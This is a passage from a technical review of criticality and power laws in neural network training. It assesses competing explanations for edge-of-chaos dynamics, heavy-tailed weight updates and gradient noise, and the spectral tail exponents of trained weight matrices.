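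Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, followed this process in a network with a single hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons. The network's phase depends on J², which is σ_w² in mean-field theory, and the critical value is again 1. J² started at 0.25 and grew linearly with the number of epochs. The test loss was lowest near J² = 1, but J² kept growing. A weight decay of 0.00009 made the network settle at the edge of chaos and gave the best test accuracy.

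This agrees with the finding that SGD does not stop at the critical point. The evidence that accuracy is best at the edge is weaker. Weights grow throughout training and overfitting sets in late, so the best epoch must fall at some intermediate weight size. Changing the learning rate, momentum or batch size mostly changed how quickly J² reached 1, so these runs cannot separate the effect of being close to the edge from the effect of the amount of training.

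A later experiment from the same group gave a different result. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained long short-term memory networks, which read text one word at a time, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They estimated σ by Wilting and Priesemann's method. In the smallest networks, with eight hidden units, σ rose during training to about 0.9 near the best epoch, still well short of the critical value of 1. Larger networks, with up to 128 units, stayed further below 1. Most networks, whatever their size, reached about 87 per cent accuracy, so closeness to criticality was not necessary for good performance on this task.

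### Transformers and critical directions

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use an operation called self-attention to combine information from different tokens (words or parts of words). *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) studied models that apply the same self-attention layer repeatedly to solve Sudoku puzzles. The most accurate models had a largest exponent of about 0.1, which makes a small disturbance grow roughly fivefold over the 16 repetitions used in training. Only models with normalisation layers reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. Models whose design made them settle to a fixed state had negative exponents and lower accuracy. These results independently support an optimum near zero, on the chaotic side, though the models lacked several parts of an ordinary transformer.

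In ordinary language models, the exponent does not approach zero in this way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured two small models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved during training. The exponent for all layers together rose during training from 0.87 to about 1.1 in a six-layer model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in a twelve-layer one. This means that the most sensitive disturbance in the six-layer model grew about 180-fold from the first layer to the last before training and about 700-fold afterwards. These figures include any growth in the signal itself, so they cannot be compared directly with those for image networks.

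The individual layers changed much more. Farid measured how strongly each layer stretched its most sensitive direction, beyond the growth of the signal, and the average exponent rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model. The end-to-end exponent λ0 rose so little because the direction one layer stretched most increasingly differed from the direction the next layer stretched most.

A network might also be close to critical in some directions and not in others. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) argues that a network can be trainable if its layers preserve the length of signals in a limited set of directions, as long as those directions persist from layer to layer. If one layer preserves only horizontal changes and the next only vertical ones, no change passes through both. *Gradient Flossing* found that improving training did not require pushing every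 exponent to zero. Neither result establishes a phase transition confined to a subspace. Farid proposes measuring all the singular values of every layer throughout the training of models with more than a billion parameters. Those measurements, together with the corresponding directions, could show whether some directions still roughly preserve signal length after training while signals in the others grow or die out.

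## Why weight updates during training follow power laws

Signal propagation describes a network whose weights are standing still. Katsnelson and colleagues looked for criticality in the movement of the weights during training. SGD changes each weight by

Δw = −η × (gradient on the current batch),

where η is the learning rate. Most of these updates are tiny and a few are large, and over part of the range their frequency falls roughly as a power of their size. Katsnelson and colleagues attribute this to a self-organised critical state. Other work offers three different explanations, two of which need no critical state at all.

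A histogram can show the updates to one weight over many training steps or combine the updates to many weights. Combining them mixes updates of different scales, because some weights receive far larger gradients than others. Katsnelson and colleagues followed single weights, whereas most other researchers have combined them, and several disagreements stem from this difference.

### Fast neurons and slow weights

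The theory of Katsnelson and colleagues starts from a difference in speed. A neuron's state x changes with every image, while a weight q changes only slightly at each step. If x and q stand for departures from their average values, the loss near a minimum is approximately

H = ½ax² + ½gq²x² + ½cq².

The middle term is the quartic coupling, so called because it multiplies four factors (q twice and x twice). Such terms are common in neural networks, since a weight multiplies a neuron's state and the loss often squares the resulting error. The derivation has three steps:

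1. Hold the weight fixed and assume that the neuron has reached equilibrium, so that the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−βH). This distribution has the greatest entropy, or spread, for a given average loss, and a larger β makes it narrower.
2. Average over the neuron's states. This gives the free energy, an effective loss for the weight that takes the neuron's entropy into account. Apart from a constant, it is F(q) = (1/2β) ln(a + gq²) + ½cq².
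3. Assume that the weight also has the greatest entropy possible for a given average free energy. Its probability is then proportional to e^(−αF), or

(a + gq²)^(−α/2β) × e^(−αcq²/2).

Where gq² is much larger than a, the first factor is close to the power law |q|^(−α/β). At still larger q, the second factor dominates and the distribution falls off as a Gaussian. In the theory, a is negative, which adds a third range very close to the average. The dynamics there are frustrated, because learning pulls the weight towards its average while the random motion of the neurons pushes it away.

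The power law comes from the logarithm in F. Its exponent is α/β, and the theory does not calculate either constant, so almost any measured exponent would fit. The first step is also doubtful for an ordinary trained network, where the image and the weights determine each neuron's state. All the randomness comes from the choice of image, which need not produce the distribution e^(−βH).

To test the theory, Katsnelson and colleagues used the digit network described earlier, which learns from one image per step. Once its training had settled, they ran another 200 epochs, or 12 million steps, and tracked a few randomly chosen weights. The distribution of each weight's changes peaked at very small sizes, followed a power law at intermediate sizes and decayed as a Gaussian at the largest. They also froze the weights and recorded the outputs of several neurons for different images. The outputs were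 distributed with two peaks, as the theory predicts for a negative a.

The three ranges match the formula, but the formula gives the distribution of a weight's position around its average, whereas the histograms show the change from one step to the next. Katsnelson and colleagues chose the change because the network seemed to hop between neighbouring minima. But with one image per step, this change is the learning rate times the gradient on that image, plus a small term that shrinks large weights. The histogram therefore mostly shows how gradients vary from image to image. Simpler causes could explain the other features too. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an image passes no gradient to its incoming weights, which would produce a peak at very small changes. A neuron that responds to some digits and not to others would have two peaks in its output.

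Their evidence for hopping is the power spectrum, which splits a weight's movement into slow and fast components. If successive changes are independent, the power at frequency f falls as 1/f². The weights followed this law at high frequencies, but at low frequencies the power rose less steeply as frequency fell. This means changes partly cancel over long periods, as they would if a restoring force around a single minimum kept the weight near its average, without any hopping.

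Katsnelson and colleagues also say that their results support the claim that the entire universe may be a neural network, since learning produces scale-free fluctuations and many physical and biological systems have them. This does not follow, because sandpiles, random walks and repeated coin tosses also produce power laws, and the same reasoning would equally support calling the universe any of these. Power laws in nature would be evidence for a learning universe only if they were less likely without learning, which the paper does not argue. Katsnelson and colleagues left the application to biology for later work, which became a theory of evolution as learning.

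### Entropy limited by information

Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Heavy-tailed update distributions arise from information-driven self-organization in nonequilibrium learning*, found that weight updates follow a power law even early in training, when the loss is still falling fast, which suggests that the power law does not depend on equilibrium. They trained networks with 10,000 to a million weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and collected the updates of all the weights. The distributions had similar heavy tails in the first 10,000 steps and in steps 20,000 to 30,000, when the loss had nearly levelled off. The exponents ranged from about 3 to 5. Heavy tails also appeared with other batch sizes, learning rates, loss functions and starting weights, and in a small transformer that predicted text one character at a time.

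Zhang and Tang explain the tails as a compromise between exploring freely and staying relevant to the task:

1. Among all possible distributions of updates, choose the one with the greatest entropy, given a fixed amount of mutual information between the updates and the activations of the neurons. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
2. The solution is p(Δw) ∝ e^(−λD), where D is the information that a particular update gives about the activations and λ is a constant that enforces the constraint.
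3. To find D, use the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution of activations is to a slight change in the update. Zhang and Tang argue that it falls as 1/|Δw|². Their argument combines an earlier result, on how a change in a neuron's activity can stand in for a change in its weights, with the assumption that noise from random batches is Gaussian.
4. Add up the information along a straight path from a tiny update to Δw. Because of the 1/|Δw|² law, each doubling of the update adds the same amount, so D = β ln|Δw| plus a constant. (This β measures sensitivity to the direction of the update and is unrelated to the β above.)
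5. Substituting D into the solution gives p(Δw) ∝ |Δw|^(−λβ).

The power law depends on the third step, because maximising entropy does not by itself produce one. If the Fisher information were constant, D would grow as |Δw|², and the same procedure would give a Gaussian. It is also unclear why training should maximise entropy, since the batch and the learning rate already determine every update.

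The mathematics resembles that of Katsnelson and colleagues. Both theories maximise entropy while fixing the average of a quantity that grows logarithmically, which always gives a power law. They differ in what they fix (the free energy of the weights or the information in the updates) and in when they should apply. Power-law tails during the fast early phase of training favour a non-equilibrium account. Even late in training, a steady loss does not imply equilibrium. In a physical system at equilibrium, every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that SGD can violate this condition because its noise is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the weights. The weights can then keep circulating after the loss has levelled off. The equilibrium derivation requires their distribution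 to depend on the free energy alone, but this need not hold while they circulate.

### Testing the information theory

Zhang and Tang do not predict the exponent's value because they do not know how λ depends on the mutual information. Instead, they tested whether the exponent stays stable, using proxies for its two factors. For λ they used an estimate of the mutual information, and for β the change in the main direction of the updates from one block of training steps to the next. During training, the first quantity rose and the second declined. Their product at one step had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the product two steps later for batches of 50 images, and 0.91 for batches of 500.

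This is weak evidence of a stable exponent, because any slowly drifting quantity will be close to its value two steps earlier. If the product were constant apart from random error, the correlation would be near zero. Fitting the exponent at many points in training would be a more direct test.

Zhang and Tang's most informative experiment used full-batch training, which computes each gradient from the entire training set and so has no noise from random batches. The updates were still heavy-tailed, so batch noise cannot be the only cause, as they point out. The result also poses a problem for their derivation, which assumes Gaussian batch noise in its third step.

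Zhang and Tang then looked for a cause in the loss itself. In trained networks, they changed 25,000 weights one at a time and measured the change in loss on the full training set. For changes of 0.01, the distribution of responses fell exponentially. For changes of 1, it followed a power law with an exponent of about 2. They conclude that the loss landscape is smooth nearby and rugged on larger scales. However, a change of 1 is very large, because their standard initialisation draws the weights of a neuron with 50 inputs from between −0.35 and 0.35. They also checked their method on artificial landscapes shaped like a smooth bowl, with a different curvature in each direction, and it correctly recovered the distribution of curvatures. A perfectly smooth bowl can therefore give power-law responses if some directions are much steeper than others. The experiment shows that the loss is far more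 sensitive to some weights than to others, but this does not require a rugged landscape.

The last piece of evidence is the timing of large updates. Zhang and Tang marked the largest 0.5 or 1 per cent of updates in the first 30,000 steps and measured the intervals between them. The intervals followed power laws with exponents of about 2.7 in fully connected networks and 2.5 in convolutional ones, which they compare to the timing of earthquakes. A change in how often large updates occur could also produce this pattern. Suppose large updates occur independently, at a rate r that falls steadily to zero during training. The number of intervals of length t is then proportional to the integral of r²e^(−rt) over all the rates, which falls as t^(−3) for long intervals. That exponent is not far from the measured values, and it requires no interaction between one large update and the next. Repeating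 the analysis within short stretches of training, where the rate is nearly constant, would show whether large updates really cluster in time.

Zhang and Tang drew the power-law line with an exponent of 4.5 in their plots as a visual guide, not a fit, and they accept that other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, might fit equally well.

### How the loss function can create a power law

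*Dataset-Learning Duality and Emergent Criticality* (Kukleva and Vanchurin, 2025) describes a much simpler mechanism that requires neither entropy nor equilibrium. The paper treats a gradient as a function of the data. If this function maps a wide range of inputs to a narrow range of small gradients, the gradients can follow a power law even when the inputs do not. Vanchurin also co-wrote the equilibrium theory, and the new paper presents this mechanism as a more microscopic description of the same phenomenon.

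Logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers with two classes, gives a simple example. Let the margin m be how far an example's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is

g = 1/(1 + e^m),

which is close to e^(−m) once the network classifies the example comfortably. Now suppose that margins lie evenly between 0 and 10, so that each unit of margin contains a tenth of the examples. A small interval of gradients dg corresponds to an interval of margins of about dg/g. The density of gradients is therefore about 1/(10g), a power law with exponent 1. It extends from 0.5 down to 0.000045, or about four factors of ten. Roughly 23 per cent of the examples have gradients between 0.001 and 0.01, and another 23 per cent between 0.0001 and 0.001.

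There is no phase transition here and no interaction between weights. The shape of the curve depends on how the margins are distributed. If the margins m follow a normal distribution, e^(−m) is lognormal, which can look like a power law's straight line on logarithmic axes over a limited range.

Kukleva and Vanchurin worked out which combinations of activation function and loss give a power law g^(−k). A sigmoid (an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1) gives k = 1 with either cross-entropy or squared error. ReLU gives k = 0, a flat distribution, with squared error, and k = 2/3 if the loss is the fourth power of the error. A function that is linear between 0 and 1 gives k = 2 with cross-entropy. They confirmed these values in a model with one input, one output, one weight and one bias, using Gaussian inputs. For a sigmoid with cross-entropy, the conversion from data to gradients followed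 an almost perfect power law, but the uneven spread of the data visibly bent the final distribution.

They then trained larger networks on MNIST, including a convolutional network with 10,000 weights, and examined the combination of weights whose updates were most closely related to the images. The updates to this combination had k near 1 with a sigmoid and cross-entropy, and k near 0 with ReLU and squared error. The images themselves had a nearly Gaussian distribution along the matching direction.

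Kukleva and Vanchurin's results suggest that the system is not at a critical point, although they call this "emergent criticality". A model with a single weight and bias has no collective phases to lie between. Exponents at a critical point should also be insensitive to the details of the parts, but here a designer can change the exponent by choosing a different loss.

The mechanism could well explain the middle range in the histograms of Katsnelson and colleagues, who measured the effect of one image at a time, but it does not explain the steeper tails that Zhang and Tang found. An exponent of 1 means that every tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of updates, whereas an exponent of 4.5 means that each range contains about 3,000 times fewer than the one below it.

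### Noise that multiplies

Steep tails can arise when random factors multiply a weight's distance from its best value again and again. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its equivalent in many dimensions. With a single weight at distance x from the minimum, each step of SGD gives

x_next = Mx + q, with M = 1 − ηh,

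where h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch and q is a random push that does not depend on x. On most batches M is between −1 and 1 and the weight moves closer to the minimum. On a batch with unusually high curvature, M is below −1, and the weight overshoots to a point further away than where it began. A run of such batches takes it very far.

Suppose the chance that the weight is further than t from the minimum settles to a constant times t^(−α). Multiplying all distances by M multiplies this chance by the average of |M|^α. For the distribution to stay the same, that average must be 1, which fixes α. For example, if each step doubles the distance with probability 1/5 and halves it otherwise, α = 2, because 4/5 + (4/5)(1/4) = 1. The update is (M − 1)x + q, so it has the same kind of tail as x.

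For Gaussian data, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues calculated the learning rate above which α falls below 2 and the variance of the weights becomes infinite:

η_crit = 2b/(σ²(d + b + 1)),

where b is the batch size, d the number of weights and σ² the variance of each input. With 100 weights and σ² = 1, the critical rate is about 0.02 for batches of one and 0.33 for batches of 20. Tails get heavier with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or greater curvature. In simulations with 100 weights, which they repeated 1,600 times from different starting points, the tails followed the predicted trends. They could not afford thousands of repetitions with neural networks, so there they treated all the weights in a layer as independent samples from one distribution.

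*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extended the result to many other models and training algorithms. The main requirement is that, however far the weights are from the optimum, a step has some chance of increasing that distance by a fixed proportion. Ordinary regression meets this requirement because its gradient grows in proportion to the distance, but a loss whose gradient levels off does not.

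Zhang and Tang reject multiplicative noise as the main cause of the tails they observed. The theory describes the distribution that weights settle into after many steps, but the tails were already there early in training. They also appeared in full-batch training, where the random variation in M disappears. The second objection is strong unless the full-batch tails come from combining weights of different scales.

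### The dispute over Gaussian noise

Multiplicative noise can create heavy tails from well-behaved data, but an earlier proposal assumed that the gradient noise itself is heavy-tailed. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set. A batch gradient is an average over many examples, so the central limit theorem suggests that the noise should be roughly Gaussian, provided the variance is finite. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the variance might be effectively infinite, in which case averages follow an α-stable distribution with α below 2. The tails of this distribution fall as |x|^(−(α+1)), unlike those of the Gaussian, which is the case α = 2.

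On CIFAR-10, they estimated α at 1.1 to 1.2 in fully connected networks and about 1.0 to 1.1 in convolutional ones, when the networks were large enough to perform well. Surprisingly, α hardly changed with batch size. A longer follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), repeated this finding. These estimates of α fit poorly with the update exponents of 3 to 5 that Zhang and Tang later reported, which correspond to α between 2 and 4. The variance is finite when the exponent is above 3, so averages over many examples should become Gaussian.

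The way Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α probably explains the low values. Their estimator compares the typical size of single noise values with that of sums of K values. Sums of Gaussian values grow as K^(1/2), and sums of α-stable values grow as K^(1/α). They applied the estimator to a single list of the noise of every weight on every batch, assuming that all weights share the same α and scale.

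Suppose instead that the noise in every weight is exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for one weight in a hundred and 0.001 for the rest. If the list mixes them evenly, a typical single value is about 0.001, but a sum of 10,000 values has a typical size of about 10, because the few noisy weights dominate it. The sum is therefore about 10,000 times larger, and the estimator gives α close to 1 even though no weight's noise has a heavy tail. A larger batch would reduce the noise in all the weights by the same factor and leave this ratio unchanged, which would also explain why batch size seemed not to matter.

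Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the distribution of gradients across weights separately from the distribution across batches. They froze the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and recorded gradients on 5,000 batches of 100 images. For an untrained network on CIFAR-10, the gradients of all 62,006 weights on a single batch were consistent with a power law in 81.8 per cent of batches and with a Gaussian in 0.3 per cent. The gradients of a single weight across batches were consistent with a Gaussian for 66.8 per cent of weights and with a power law for none. Trained networks gave similar results.

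The heavy tail in the combined data is therefore real, but it describes differences between weights, not the noise in any one of them. Xie and colleagues traced it to the covariance matrix of the gradients, whose eigenvalues follow a power law. The power law appeared even with random labels and in a two-layer linear network, so it does not depend on learning anything useful. The noise in individual weights is not perfectly Gaussian, since about a third of the weights failed both tests, and the proportion consistent with a Gaussian stayed well below 95 per cent even with batches of 1,000.

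Combining weights whose updates differ in scale could also produce the tails Zhang and Tang found. If each weight's updates are Gaussian and the number of weights with scale s falls as s^(−4), the combined updates have a tail with exponent 4. This would work in full-batch training too, because gradients still differ between weights when there is no batch noise. Combining weights cannot explain the results of Katsnelson and colleagues, who followed weights one at a time. Their histograms do not contradict Xie and colleagues, however, because a curve that is a power law only in the middle and Gaussian at the end would fail a test for a power-law tail.

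Xie and colleagues did not test large transformers, and results for language may differ. As *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) points out, a few words are very common and most are rare. The weights that represent a rare word receive a substantial gradient on the few batches that contain it and almost none on the others, so the data alone could give them heavy-tailed noise. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in a small language model trained on web text. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, as multiplicative noise would. But the study used Şimşekli and colleagues' method to estimate the tail, so the estimate may have the same weakness. Huang and Deng say the α-stable picture is still actively debated, with multiplicative noise and word frequencies as the main alternatives. For image networks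 with ordinary batch sizes, the evidence now favours noise that is close to Gaussian in most weights but has very different strengths in different directions.

### Heavy tails and generalisation

The dispute matters because heavy-tailed noise might explain why SGD finds solutions that generalise well. Many researchers believe that these solutions lie in wide, flat valleys of the loss. Under Gaussian noise, weights climb out of a valley gradually, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the valley's depth. Şimşekli and colleagues argued that α-stable noise produces occasional jumps that carry the weights straight out, so the escape time depends on the valley's width, not its depth. The weights would then leave narrow valleys quickly and stay longer in wide ones.

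In their example with two valleys, the time spent in each is proportional to its width raised to the power α. The weights spend 2.8 times as long in a valley twice as wide when α = 1.5, but only twice as long when α = 1. Heavier tails (smaller α) therefore weaken the preference for wide valleys, although they speed up movement between valleys. The argument also assumes α-stable noise of equal strength in every direction, which the measurements of Xie and colleagues contradict. Gaussian noise can also favour flat valleys, because gradient noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most, so it can push weights out of sharp valleys and weaken in flat ones.

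Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues link the heavy tails to generalisation through the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Earlier experiments had found that a higher ratio often improves test performance, and their theory shows that it also makes the tails heavier. But the ratio also controls the strength of ordinary Gaussian noise, so the correlation does not establish whether the tails or the noise strength improves performance. Hodgkinson and Mahoney compared multiplicative and additive noise more directly, in a network with 16 hidden neurons. SGD with one example per step often jumped between regions of the loss, whereas gradient descent with additive noise of similar average covariance did not. This supports the idea that multiplicative noise helps exploration, but they did not measure whether the jumps improved generalisation. Heavy tails in the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices also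 correlate with test accuracy, but they are a separate phenomenon and may have different causes.

Heavy tails can also make training worse. In an artificial problem in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, plain averaging with SGD came closest to the right answer without heavy-tailed noise, but methods that limit or rescale large gradients came closer with it. Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's updates, removes much of the tail. Zhang and Tang suggest this is one reason SGD sometimes generalises better than Adam, but their experiments do not separate the effect of the tail from the effects of other differences between the two algorithms.

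### Measurements that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could first test whether the power law comes from combining weights whose gradients differ in typical size. This would involve freezing a network, recording every weight's gradient on many separate images, and dividing each gradient by the standard deviation for its weight before combining them. If the power law disappears, it came from differences between weights. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related method for language models. It holds the weights fixed and studies how the overall size of the gradient error varies from batch to batch. Since each batch contributes a single number, differences between weights cannot create a false heavy tail.

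If a power law remains in single weights, switching from a sigmoid with cross-entropy to ReLU with squared error would test the mechanism of Kukleva and Vanchurin. Under that mechanism, the exponent should fall from about 1 to about 0. Neither entropy theory gives a reason to expect this change. Multiplicative noise acts only while the weights are changing, so freezing the network should remove its effect. Resuming training with a higher learning rate or smaller batches should make the tails heavier. Training a small network many times would give the distribution of a single weight without assuming that different weights have the same distribution.

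The two entropy theories need tests of their assumptions as well as their conclusions. For the equilibrium theory, one could estimate β from the neurons' states and α from the broad Gaussian range of a weight's position, and check whether α/β matches the exponent in the middle range. For the theory of Zhang and Tang, one could measure the Fisher information over a wide range of update sizes, with and without random batches, to see whether it falls as 1/|Δw|².

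Even a correct prediction of the exponent would not establish that the network is critical. Neither group identified a control parameter that moves the network between two phases, or showed that training returns the network to the boundary between them after a disturbance. Finite-size scaling would be a practical first test. If a critical state produces the power law, the upper cut-off of the power law should increase systematically with network size, after correcting for the change in typical update size. Zhang and Tang's networks differ in size by a factor of 100, which is enough for a first attempt.

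## Power laws in trained weights and representations

Training changes a network's weights through many small updates, and the resulting weight matrices can contain power laws, usually in their eigenvalues rather than their individual weights. Power laws also occur in a network's representations, the patterns of activation that its hidden neurons produce in response to inputs. Some researchers interpret both as signs that training has brought the network to a critical point.

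### The eigenvalues of a weight matrix

Suppose a layer has N inputs and M neurons, with N at least as large as M, and its weights form a matrix W. The correlation matrix

X = WᵀW/N

records how similar the incoming weights of each pair of neurons are. It has M eigenvalues, and their distribution is the spectrum of the layer. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that the layer stretches strongly.

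If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, the eigenvalues of a very large matrix all lie between two sharp edges:

λ± = v(1 ± √(M/N))².

This result is part of the Marchenko–Pastur law. With v = 1, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4 if the matrix is square, and from 0.25 to 2.25 if it has four times as many rows as columns. The upper edge is blurred in a finite matrix, but only by about 0.02 with 400 columns or more. An eigenvalue far above the edge therefore shows that the weights are no longer independent random numbers.

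Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared this law with the spectra of trained networks. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of one matrix rose from about 3.2 to 7.2, while most others stayed within the random range. The spectra of larger image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception had no clear edge and ended in a heavy tail that a power law fitted well. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports such tails in nearly every architecture examined, across almost 7,500 matrices.

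Martin and Mahoney call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that limits overfitting, and here training seems to provide it without the designer adding it. They sorted spectra by shape into six "phases", including random-like, a random bulk with a few outliers, heavy-tailed, and a collapsed state in which one or a few eigenvalues dominate. In a miniature AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 images to 2 changed the spectrum from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. But the spectrum changed continuously, so the phases classify shapes and do not by themselves imply a phase transition.

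### The tail exponent and why 2 is special

Above some starting value λ_min, the density of eigenvalues in a heavy-tailed layer is roughly

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

The tail exponent α measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times λ_min, and if α is 4, only a thousandth are. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) report exponents between 2 and 6 for 80 to 90 per cent of the layers in large, well-trained networks. Smaller values within this range tend to go with better networks, and Martin and Hinrichs regard 2 as ideal.

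The estimated exponent depends on where the tail is taken to start. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer with two almost equally good starting points, and they suggest that another group found no power laws because it did not fit the starting point and the exponent together. A straight line on logarithmic axes does not establish a power law, so *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) also fits some alternative distributions.

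The special status of α = 2 comes from the theory of random matrices with heavy-tailed entries. If the entries follow a power law with exponent 1 + μ, and μ is below 4, the eigenvalues of a very large matrix have α = 1 + μ/2. At μ = 2, where α = 2, the variance of the entries becomes infinite. So does the average eigenvalue of X, because it equals the average squared weight. Martin and Hinrichs say that the variance of the eigenvalues becomes infinite below α = 2, but that already happens at α = 3. They interpret α = 2 as a phase boundary between generalisation and overfitting.

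The analogy with random matrices is loose because trained weight matrices rarely have heavy-tailed entries. Martin and Hinrichs themselves report that the entries almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential. Training also doesn't seem to hold the layers' exponents at 2, since they vary widely and some are below 2. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) mention self-organised criticality and multiplicative noise as possible causes of the spectra's heavy tails, but they doubt that a single mechanism explains every case.

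### Predicting accuracy without test data

The exponent would be useful, whatever causes the tails, if it could identify good networks without test data. Martin and colleagues calculated a weighted exponent for publicly available image classifiers, the average over layers of α × log λ_max, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. They compared it with the published test errors and with two simpler measures, the average over layers of log λ_max and the average over layers of the logarithm of the sum of squared weights. The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit explains.

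| Series | Networks | Weighted exponent | Largest eigenvalue | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The weighted exponent predicts test error well, but the largest eigenvalue alone does slightly better in two of the four series. Three of the series contain six networks or fewer. Deeper networks in a series tend to be more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would predict test error well. The strongest evidence for the exponent comes from the ResNet-1K series, which has 19 networks and in which the exponent predicts error best.

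The weighted exponent failed when Martin and colleagues compared a poorly trained language model with a better one. OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better data. Yet its weighted exponent was higher (9.62 against 7.01), which should indicate a worse network. GPT probably scored lower because many of its layers had abnormally small largest eigenvalues. The plain exponent revealed the problem because GPT had many layers with unusually large α. But the plain exponent is worse at ranking good networks of different depths, so a user needs some idea of a network's quality before choosing between the two. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), which splits the weighted exponent into its two parts, reports a Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

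The measure's developers ran most of these tests. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) builds on their work and finds that the weighted exponent is negatively correlated with test accuracy during training. That agrees with the theory, although many properties of a network change steadily while its accuracy rises. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) shows that simple statistics of the weights can predict accuracy without fitting a power law. Its predictors ranked convolutional networks with an R² above 0.98, but they had to be trained on other networks of known accuracy, which the tail exponent does not require.

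The healthy range of α also varies between papers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 and treats larger values as a sign of an under-trained, nearly random layer. A layer with α = 5 would fail this standard, though it would fall within the healthy range given elsewhere. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks with exponents near or below 2 can generalise poorly, while some very well-trained networks have layers far above 2. The exponent is therefore useful for comparing similar networks, but a value of 2 does not reliably identify the best one.

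### A theory of the exponent

SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) is an attempt to explain why the exponent works. It adapts a student–teacher model, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Martin and Hinrichs take a trained layer as the teacher and consider all student matrices with a similar spectrum. The layer's quality depends on the average overlap between the students and the teacher.

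Two assumptions make this average calculable. One is that everything that helps the layer to generalise lies in the directions belonging to the tail of the spectrum. The other is that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, or equivalently

Σ ln λ_i = 0.

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, for example, satisfy this condition. The condition lets Martin and Hinrichs replace an average over weight matrices with one over correlation matrices, because the change of variables then preserves volume. They compare this to one step of renormalisation, the method physicists use to study critical points by averaging out detail scale by scale. They then write the squared quality as a sum over the tail eigenvalues and use further approximations to recover α and the weighted exponent.

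The theory takes the measured spectrum as an input and does not require α = 2 for the best performance. The evidence for 2 comes from experiments in which the two conditions, α = 2 and a tail-eigenvalue product of 1, coincide. In a three-layer network, the product approached 1 as α approached 2, and accuracy began to fall beyond that point. The conditions measure different things, since doubling every weight leaves α unchanged but multiplies each eigenvalue by four. Their agreement therefore also depends on how the researchers normalise the matrix. They report that the product condition often holds fairly well in layers with α below 2, which are overfitted according to the theory, so this condition alone cannot reliably identify the boundary.

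A small exponent can also have a trivial cause. A few huge weights, or a shift in the average weight, can create a large eigenvalue unrelated to anything the network has learned. Martin and Hinrichs detect these cases by shuffling the entries of the weight matrix. Shuffling destroys learned correlations, so any eigenvalue that still lies well beyond the range expected for a random matrix is spurious. They produced such eigenvalues by training with very small batches or high learning rates, and both α and test performance fell. Smaller batches therefore improve a network only up to a point, even though the tail keeps getting heavier.

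### "Critical neurons"

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, looked for a phase transition during training. They use "critical neurons" to mean strongly active neurons that matter for a particular task, so the term does not itself refer to a critical point. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST and drew a link between any two neurons whose activations were correlated above a chosen threshold.

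The links multiplied until about step 100 and then thinned out, leaving a smaller, more compact network by step 200,000. Around step 100, the loss had completed most of its early fall, the largest connected cluster grew in proportion to the number of neurons M, and the susceptibility jumped. Liu and Wang interpret this as a continuous transition like percolation, in which scattered clusters join into one that spans the system.

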